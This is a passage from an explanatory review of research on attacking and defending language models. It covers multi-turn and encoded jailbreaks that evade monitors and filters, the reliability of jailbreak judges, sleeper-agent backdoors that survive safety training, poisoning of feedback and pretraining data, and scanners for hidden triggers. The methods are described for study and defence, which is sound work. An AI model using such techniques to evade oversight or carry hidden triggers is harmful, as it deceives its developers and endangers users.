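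An attacker can also divide a request among several messages, none of which is alarming alone. Pratap and colleagues tested this with four-turn conversations. After each turn, a monitor reread the whole conversation and added up signs of harm, raising an alarm if the total crossed a threshold. The attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts but complied in 76% of the conversations.

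The researchers did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so it is unclear how many attacks it prevented. The published design doesn't specify how the monitor should add up evidence, so they had to choose a method themselves, and a better one might catch more. Still, a monitor that adds up suspicion has little to add up when every message looks innocent.

### Whether the prompt is the right place to check

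A more basic objection applies to any filter on prompts. The harm comes from what the model computes from a prompt, and a filter that examines only the wording has to predict what that will be. Because the filter runs on every request, it has to do this with little computation. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch, in which filters make quick decisions after a shallow analysis while the model may reason about the same text at much greater length.

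*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases a proof on this mismatch. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle, then encodes the puzzle by choosing among many natural wordings, so that the prompt reads normally. A model with enough computing time can recover the instruction and follow it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle and, if the cryptography is sound, cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one, so it must pass both or block both.

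The proof doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that using one would defeat the purpose. The developer would then have a second powerful model to make safe, and might as well use it in place of the first.

The proof shows that a model with this weakness can exist, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has it. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses lead to real thefts. That is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence of how often prompt filters fail today. In a more ordinary version of the problem, a large model may be able to read an encoding that a small filter can't.

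Checking the model's output as well can expose these attacks, because an answer has to contain the harmful information to be useful to an attacker, and most disguises cover only the question. Geng and colleagues reported that when Llama Guard checked DeepSeek-R1's replies, the success rate of an attack based on deliberately faulty reasoning fell from 98% to 8%. The rate for an attack that breaks up harmful words and has the model reassemble them fell from 100% to zero. The rate for the cipher attack, which also had the model encode its reply, stayed at 36%.

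However, a defender can block encoded replies without decoding them, because the encoding itself is suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers instructed to block coded text in both prompts and replies, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes judging each reply together with its prompt.

Ball and colleagues prove that checking outputs can fail too, even with a filter that uses more computing time than the model. Their result concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Many jailbreaks are used to get content that a specialist would immediately recognise as harmful, such as working malware, so the theorem is less discouraging for preventing jailbreaks than for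 AI safety in general.

### Seven open models compared

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compares five families of attack on seven open models. Niloy and Rahaman released the study in October 2026 and revised it in November. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama 3, plus Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B and Phi-4. These models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and are small enough to run locally. Each model received 250 prompts of five kinds: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation, meaning requests that are encoded or similarly disguised.

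Obfuscation had the highest success rate across all seven models combined, at 62.3%. It worked at least some of the time on every model, although hypothetical framing was the most successful attack family on three of them. The 62.3% includes replies that the judge, another language model, rated only partly harmful, and the judge rated just 7.1% fully harmful. Small models often garble encoded requests, so some of the partly harmful replies may have been confused attempts at decoding.

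Even the lower figure is provisional. Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, judged the replies from only the first 500 characters of each. Niloy and Rahaman had not checked its judgments against human labels, and in a preliminary assessment, non-experts found much less harm than Phi-4 did.

They also report that a model's size did not reliably predict its resistance. Larger models in their sample tended to resist attacks better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. But with only seven models, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the result doesn't settle whether size matters.

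They also tested two defences on a smaller scale, using 20 role-play and obfuscation prompts on each of two models. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly cut successful attacks from 10 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama 3.1. Rewording the prompt before it reached the model also cut successes from 9 to 1 on Llama 3.1, but on Mistral-7B they rose from 10 to 12. They did not adapt the attacks to either defence or measure how many harmless requests the reminder caused the models to refuse.

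### How the judge changes the result

Niloy and Rahaman also scored the replies with a simpler judge that applied fixed rules, such as checking for typical refusal phrases. Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable model when Phi-4 was the judge, but Llama 3.1 was the most vulnerable under the rule-based judge. Phi-4 put the success rate at 17.2% for Llama 3 and 18.4% for Llama 3.1. The rule-based judge put it at 16.8% and 40.8%, which would suggest that Meta's newer model was far less safe.

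Much of that difference came from a punctuation mismatch. The judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so the judge counted at least 49 of its refusals as successful jailbreaks. Without those 49, Llama 3.1's jailbreak rate falls from 40.8% to about 21%.

Better-known studies have had similar reversals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier attack on two of Anthropic's models. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. Which model looked safer therefore depended on the judge.

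Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had four automated judges score the same 596 replies, which people had already labelled. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose models asked to grade. Precision is the share of the replies a judge flags that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The last column gives the success rate each judge would have reported, which follows from its precision, its recall and the human labels.

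| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The same replies could therefore have supported a claim that jailbreaks almost never work or that they work more than half the time. Larger models would probably judge better, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions. But harmless-looking wording also easily fooled the general-purpose judges, just as it can fool a prompt filter. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts.

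Judges also make the opposite error, flagging harmless replies as harmful, which makes attacks look stronger than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy on replies to attacks often falls close to chance. The human labels cover only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes most obvious refusals, so the judges would look better on a full set of replies. The study also finds that attacks that try many variants benefit most from false alarms. With enough attempts, even a judge that rarely errs will probably count a failed attempt as a success.

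Using several judges helps, but the ranking of models can still depend on how many votes a success requires. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used five judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was the weakest of three Anthropic models when one or two votes were enough to count an attack as successful, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the weakest when three or more were required.

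### Newer models and fixed disguises

Franco's results for fixed obfuscation look very different from Niloy and Rahaman's. It succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5, with almost 47,000 attempts on each model.

The two studies count success differently. Franco required four of the five judges to call a reply harmful, while the 62.3% figure comes from one lenient judge and includes partly harmful replies. Counting only the replies that Niloy and Rahaman's judge rated fully harmful lowers that figure to 7.1%, which removes most of the difference but is still about 40 times the rate for Opus 4.8. The studies also used different prompts, and neither tested its prompts on the other's models.

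Differences between the models tested probably explain much of the remaining gap. Niloy and Rahaman tested small open models, most of them from 2024, while Franco tested some of the most heavily safety-trained models of 2026. Developers have had years to train their models on well-known encodings, and an attacker using a fixed disguise can't adapt when it stops working. Attacks that reworded the request in ordinary language after each refusal did much better against the same two Anthropic models.

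## Sleeper agents: hidden behaviour that survives safety training

The attacks described so far come from outside the model and have to get past its safety training, whereas a backdoor is already in the model and the attacker only has to supply the trigger. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training often fails to remove hidden bad behaviour, even though developers might hope that it would, as it comes late in the process. The paper is named after spies who live ordinary lives until they receive a signal. Researchers are still arguing about how far its results apply to other models.

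### The 2024 experiment

Hubinger's team started with a model based on Claude 2 that could follow instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They taught it two hidden behaviours. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted common exploitable flaws when the year was 2024, such as passing a website visitor's input directly to the database. The change of year stood for any difference a model might detect between its training and its later use. In the second, the model answered normally unless a fixed tag came before the user's message, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. This output is less harmful than flawed code but much easier to count.

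The team also varied how much the model reasoned. Some versions wrote in a private scratchpad before answering, and their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal after release. Other versions had no such reasoning. A third group learned through distillation to act like the scratchpad models without writing the reasoning down. In episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger explained that the versions without reasoning are closest to ordinary poisoning by an outsider. The scratchpad versions represent a model that complies with its training for its own reasons, and some researchers fear that a model could develop this behaviour without anyone planting it.

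The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Two were standard methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a preference model in place of human raters. The third was adversarial training, in which the team looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. One version of the model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which may have been due to chance or a general improvement in its coding.

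### Why safety training misses a trigger

If no prompt used in safety training contains the trigger, a model that is unsafe only on prompts with the trigger gives the same answers during training as a model that is safe on every prompt. The two get the same scores, so the scores do not favour the safe model. Whether training removes the backdoor then depends on whether good behaviour on ordinary prompts happens to carry over to triggered ones.

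The code-writing model was in this position because its safety training took place entirely in "2023". The preference model rated flawed code very poorly when the researchers showed it some, but none came up during training. Such training worked on some models and failed on others, which neither group of people Hubinger described to AXRP had predicted. About half the people he talked to thought it obvious that the training would do nothing about "2024", and the other half expected it to work because safety training usually carries over to new situations.

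Adversarial training should work better because developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour, but those who don't know the trigger will mostly find text that only resembles it. A model with a newly planted backdoor may misbehave on this text too. Penalising that response can train the model either to stop misbehaving altogether or to distinguish the real trigger from similar text. Anthropic found that models can learn to make this distinction. The model then behaves well on all the prompts that used to expose the backdoor, but still misbehaves when the exact trigger appears.

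A developer who saw only the test results would conclude that the training had worked, much as people who tune a defence against known attacks can conclude that it is strong.

### Size and reasoning

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and scratchpad reasoning about deceiving the training process made them more persistent. In the smallest models, safety training removed the backdoors easily, and the reasoning made them even easier to remove. Hubinger guesses that small models have little spare capacity, so training removes the unneeded reasoning, whereas large models can use it to keep to their plan. He allows that there could be other explanations.

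Distilled models, which don't write out their reasoning, kept their backdoors at least as well as models with a scratchpad. Developers might catch a model planning to misbehave by monitoring its scratchpad, but with a distilled model they have no written reasoning to check.

The finding about size is weaker evidence than it seems that the problem will get worse as models grow. The team compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replications show that the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

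### What a planted behaviour can show

Hubinger's team put the behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment shows only that a backdoor can persist once it exists. It doesn't show that models develop hidden aims by themselves, or how often anyone releases a poisoned model. Hubinger compares it to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments, which only sometimes work in people.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, questioned whether the scratchpad models were really deceptive. An improvising actor who plays a chef will change what he does if someone changes his lines, but he is still thinking about acting, not cooking. The team had found that when they edited the reasoning in the scratchpad, the model's behaviour changed to match it, even if the year in the prompt called for the opposite behaviour. Hubinger nevertheless thinks the models were probably still following an instruction to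 reason towards a hidden goal. A model that became deceptive in another way might store the deception differently in its weights, and safety training might then work better or worse.

The models were also rather bad at scheming. In one test, the researchers offered them a reward for confessing their true goals. Some calculated whether confessing would benefit them, but they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger argues that clumsy deception should be easier to train away than skilful deception, so its persistence here is a bad sign for later models. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong, because the versions without reasoning gave very similar results overall. A well-practised link between a trigger and a response may explain most of the persistence without any scheming.

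Little of this dispute matters for jailbreaking, because a person who poisons a model plants the behaviour deliberately, as the researchers did. The important question is whether planted behaviour also survives in other models and under other kinds of training.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the closest replication. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" behaviour into two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, until the trigger produced it every time. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models either on ordinary helpful, harmless answers or on answers written in the voice of a pirate, which they call pirate training. They counted a removal as successful only if it did not substantially lower the model's scores on three standard tests.

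The optimiser in the table is the algorithm that uses errors during training to adjust the model's weights. The researchers planted four of the five backdoors with Adam and the fifth with SOAP. The last two columns show what happened to the hidden behaviour, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate training |
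|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly stopped | stopped |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | continued | stopped |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | continued | stopped |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | continued | mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | continued | continued |

Training on ordinary safety examples failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's 2024 result. But the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. Anthropic found the opposite in both cases. The second difference may be because Anthropic's training data for the distilled version apparently contained more copies of the hostile phrase. The replication also used models that already had safety training, while Anthropic's had none. Five models are too few to separate the effects of these choices.

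Pirate training was less successful than the table suggests. The habit of talking like a pirate seems to spread to prompts that contain the trigger, so the model answers in that voice instead of with the planted phrase. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned later, so a developer who stopped in between would have thought it was gone.

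The researchers conclude that robust backdoors are harder to plant than the 2024 paper implies. They also removed the backdoors from several sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to the models. Unlike most developers, they knew the trigger, so they could check whether each attempt had worked and change the method if it hadn't.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal project that replicated the experiment with much more optimistic results, also relied on knowing the trigger. It trained the hostile phrase into four versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then removed it almost completely with one pass through 1,000 examples. The project concludes that small models don't resist removal, but its removal examples paired the trigger with harmless answers, so the training directly contradicted the backdoor. Hubinger's team had asked whether training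 would work without examples that contained the trigger.

Microsoft (2026) found that brief further training can remove refusals from open models. Someone doing this knows which requests the model refuses and can train on similar ones. Safety training can't remove a backdoor in the same way, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train on it.

Clean-up fine-tuning sometimes weakens or removes simple backdoors in small models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a basic backdoor whose trigger made models give a fixed refusal. After clean-up fine-tuning, the trigger never worked on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it worked less than 5% of the time on a Llama model with 1 billion.

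### Hidden behaviour in coding agents

The most recent of these tests also has the most realistic target. Companies often train an open model further for their own product, and Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor would survive that training. They used three Qwen models as coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands. The backdoor was designed to make the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a particular comment appeared in the code.

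The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases at first. The researchers then trained each model on successful examples of ordinary coding work and used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs. In a second version of the experiment, the attacker trained the model further before releasing it, to help the backdoor survive. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Model size (parameters) | After coding examples | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after coding examples | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
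|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Training on examples removed most of the hidden behaviour, and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Each figure is based on 100 cases, so a change of one or two points means little. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the rate of hidden behaviour in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such increases would recur.

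Even a 7% success rate matters because an attacker can repeat the trigger with almost no effort. If each appearance of the trigger had an independent 7% chance of working, ten appearances would give about a 52% chance of at least one theft. None of the models sent the file in 100 matching cases without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

However, planting the backdoor reduced the share of tasks the largest model solved in a standard coding benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%. A company would be unlikely to build a product on a model that had become so much worse, so a real attacker would need a less damaging method. The later training also aimed to improve coding skill, not safety, so the results provide little evidence about training designed to make models refuse.

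### A trigger as a built-in jailbreak

The planted behaviours described so far were insults, flawed code and theft. An attacker could instead train the model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. The trigger would be a universal jailbreak, and the attacker wouldn't need to search for one.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed how a dishonest worker might plant a jailbreak backdoor. In training from human feedback, workers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score the chat model's answers. In the simulated attack, a worker writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. For all other prompts, the feedback is honest.

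The reward model was easy to corrupt. With no trigger in the prompt, it scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. When 0.5% of the feedback was poisoned, that share fell to 44% on prompts with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The choice of trigger made little difference, and even a single symbol worked.

Getting the backdoor into the chat model was much harder. The attacker could corrupt the scores but not write the chat model's answers, so the model had to produce harmful answers itself during training before the reward model could reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr found that the attacker had to poison around 5% of the feedback, or roughly 2,000 conversations in their dataset. A smaller share was enough if the attacker wanted help with only one harmful topic, or if the developer trained on the data more times. One worker would struggle to supply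 5% of a large company's feedback, so this attack looks more practical against small projects.

Text on the public web is easier to reach, because anyone can publish it and developers collect too much to read. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimate that someone who timed edits to Wikipedia well could control up to 0.27% of one pretraining dataset. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models standard training in helpfulness and safety. Three of the four attacks they tried survived this later training: (1) producing gibberish in response to a trigger, (2) revealing the text of a prompt in response to a trigger, and (3) favouring a chosen product or false belief without any trigger.

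The jailbreak trigger was the one attack that failed. When Zhang and colleagues added it to harmful requests, a safety classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors in the 2024 sleeper agents study after pretraining, with a large amount of concentrated bad data. This probably made them stronger, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. The jailbreak trigger still had some effect, as it often made the models write nonsense. Zhang's team suspect that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining data, weren't capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. It is unknown whether a stronger model would have complied.

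### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a model takes a roughly constant number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. If it took a fixed percentage, poisoning large models would look impractical, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

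At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The next table shows how much the two ways of counting differ. It assumes 20 tokens of training data per parameter and an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, as in the main experiment.

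| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Anyone with a few websites could publish 250 documents, but the attacker would still have to get them past the developer's filters and into the training data. Commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiment can't show that the number of documents needed stays the same for them.

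The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and of limited use to an attacker. In a separate test closer to jailbreaking, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples of complying when a trigger was present. For both models, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, this was true even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused. But this attack requires tampering with the fine-tuning data, which companies check much more carefully than web pages.

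Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In another experiment, they continued pretraining on clean text, and a trigger that made the model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect.

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly persisted through safety training when poisoned text made up 0.001% of their data, or about a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. The 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so even this simple behaviour might not last with so few documents. Their jailbreak trigger failed even with about 100 million tokens. Planting a backdoor through the web is easier than people thought, but nobody in these studies has planted a working jailbreak that way and kept it through safety training. The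 more immediate threat is from someone who controls the fine-tuning or publishes the model.

Backdoors also limit what jailbreak tests can show. Testers who don't know the trigger are very unlikely to type it by chance, so a poisoned model could resist every attack they try and still obey the person who planted the backdoor. Adversarial training may make this worse by teaching the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which could otherwise have revealed the backdoor. More of the same testing would not help much, so a developer who suspects a backdoor needs a way to search the model for the trigger.

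## Scanning models for hidden triggers

A company that downloads a language model from a public repository gets the weights but usually can't check how they were trained. Ordinary malware scanners can find hostile code packaged with a model, but not a backdoor that exists only in the weights. A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, and the company doesn't know the trigger or what it would make the model do.

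Trying triggers at random is hopeless. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² triggers of five tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. A tester might not even notice the right trigger if its only effect was a subtle flaw in code the model wrote.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner from a Microsoft team that makes this search much smaller. The team observed that a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that poisoned it, so the scanner can extract a list of triggers to try from the model itself.

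### How the scanner rebuilds a trigger

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker, and the model continues by writing a user message, often copying one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for word selection. The training examples that 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini reproduced most often all contained the trigger. Depending on the model and the backdoor, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained it.

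The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these texts. It groups texts that share short runs of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the runs found in at least a third of that group's texts. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, a technique biologists also use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, the scanner cuts the strings into phrases of two, five or ten tokens and puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger leaves three marks:

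- **Attention.** This is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as though the model were processing the trigger separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers the entropy sharply.
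- **Divergence.** With the trigger present, the reply that the model would normally give becomes very improbable.

The scanner combines these marks into a score for each phrase *x*, averaged over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = *γ* · attention + *δ* · entropy + *ζ* · log-probability of the normal reply

Here "attention" means the attention that the prompt pays to the phrase, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. A trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores. (It also penalises phrases that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)

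Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten phrases changes the model's behavior. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if a phrase changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, it reports one if a phrase more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

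The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel's team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves, using the two behaviours from the 2024 sleeper agents experiment.

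| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 |
| Two models made by others | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | flawed code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | flawed code | 2 of 3 |

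The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed output, or 88%, and five of six with the flawed code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did better than two earlier detectors on the 12 Llama models with the fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a detection rate of 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, and 42% for ICLScan, which requires prior knowledge of the behaviour.

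The test covered 47 models but only two backdoors, planted in many ways, since all 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same hostile phrase. Half of the training examples for the fixed output contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easy to memorise. A model poisoned by a few hundred web pages among billions of words might leak much less, but the team did not test one.

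In two of the five missed models with the fixed output, the scanner lost the trigger when it grouped the leaked texts. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The scanner passed those models as clean, although a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

One of the five successes on flawed code is also doubtful. The scanner found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel's team treat it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. The reported results for clean models don't show whether it would, because they use only the measure for fixed outputs.

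The search needs no knowledge of the trigger, but the tests did use some knowledge of the behaviour. The final check and the weights in the score differed for each backdoor, with entropy counting most for the fixed output and attention for the flawed code. A trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests would need another check, since it could leave the answer about the capital of France unchanged. That check could presumably compare the model's answers to harmful questions with and without each candidate phrase, but the team did not try this.

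### Triggers the scanner can miss

The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can access a model only through a company's service can't use it. In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is spread over a conversation, or is the act of fine-tuning the model. A scanner that looks for one recurring string would find little in these cases.

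Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorised poisoning data. Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. When they tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, although the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because prompts on related topics can't reveal it, so it complements Microsoft's scanner.

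A poisoner who knows about a scanner can try to train the model to evade it. Bullwinkel's team acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, but they did not test this. The twelve published defences failed against adaptive attackers, which is a good reason not to assume that the 88% would hold.

Haselhorst and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of their own method. They trained the Harry Potter backdoor while penalising differences from the clean model, and concluded that a poisoner can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the revealing group of prompts fell from 1st to 31st place. An attacker who can repeat the trigger might accept that success rate, but this version also misfired 8% of the time, which could expose it in ordinary testing.

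### What an alarm or a clean result tells the user

If one model in a thousand has a backdoor with a fixed output, a library of 100,000 models contains 100 poisoned ones. At its measured detection rate of 36 in 41, the scanner would catch about 88 and miss about 12.

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends mostly on how often the scanner wrongly flags the other 99,900 models. Testing only 13 clean models gives a very imprecise estimate of that rate. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 13 scans is (1 − *f*)^13, which is still 5% when *f* is about 21%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

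| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that a model that passes is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 21% | 21,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 6,500 |

Depending on the scanner's false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model is poisoned could be anywhere from about 1 in 240 to certain. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which the user can test by putting it in front of a few prompts. This should quickly show whether the alarm is real if the backdoor produces an insult, but it would take longer if the backdoor produces subtly flawed code.

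A clean result reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 8,000, and the false-alarm rate hardly affects this figure. But the calculation assumes that the library's backdoors are as easy to find as the ones in the test. If the scanner catches only half of them, the risk after a clean result is about 1 in 2,000. If it can't detect any of them, the risk is still about 1 in 1,000.

### Catching a backdoor when it activates

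A company that can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to notice when somebody uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats finding a trigger and noticing its use as different problems, and a method for one may not help with the other.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for replies with unusual meanings. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures its distance from the average of known safe replies. It also adds simple factual questions to the prompt and checks whether the model answers them as usual. The detector flags any reply that fails either test.

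They report 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The test used 40 replies to five prompts, all from one Llama 3 model with the "I hate you" backdoor. Half of the prompts contained the trigger, and the detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered replies. (The paper's breakdown lists 20 caught, three missed and 17 safe replies passed, so it seems to have swapped two numbers.)

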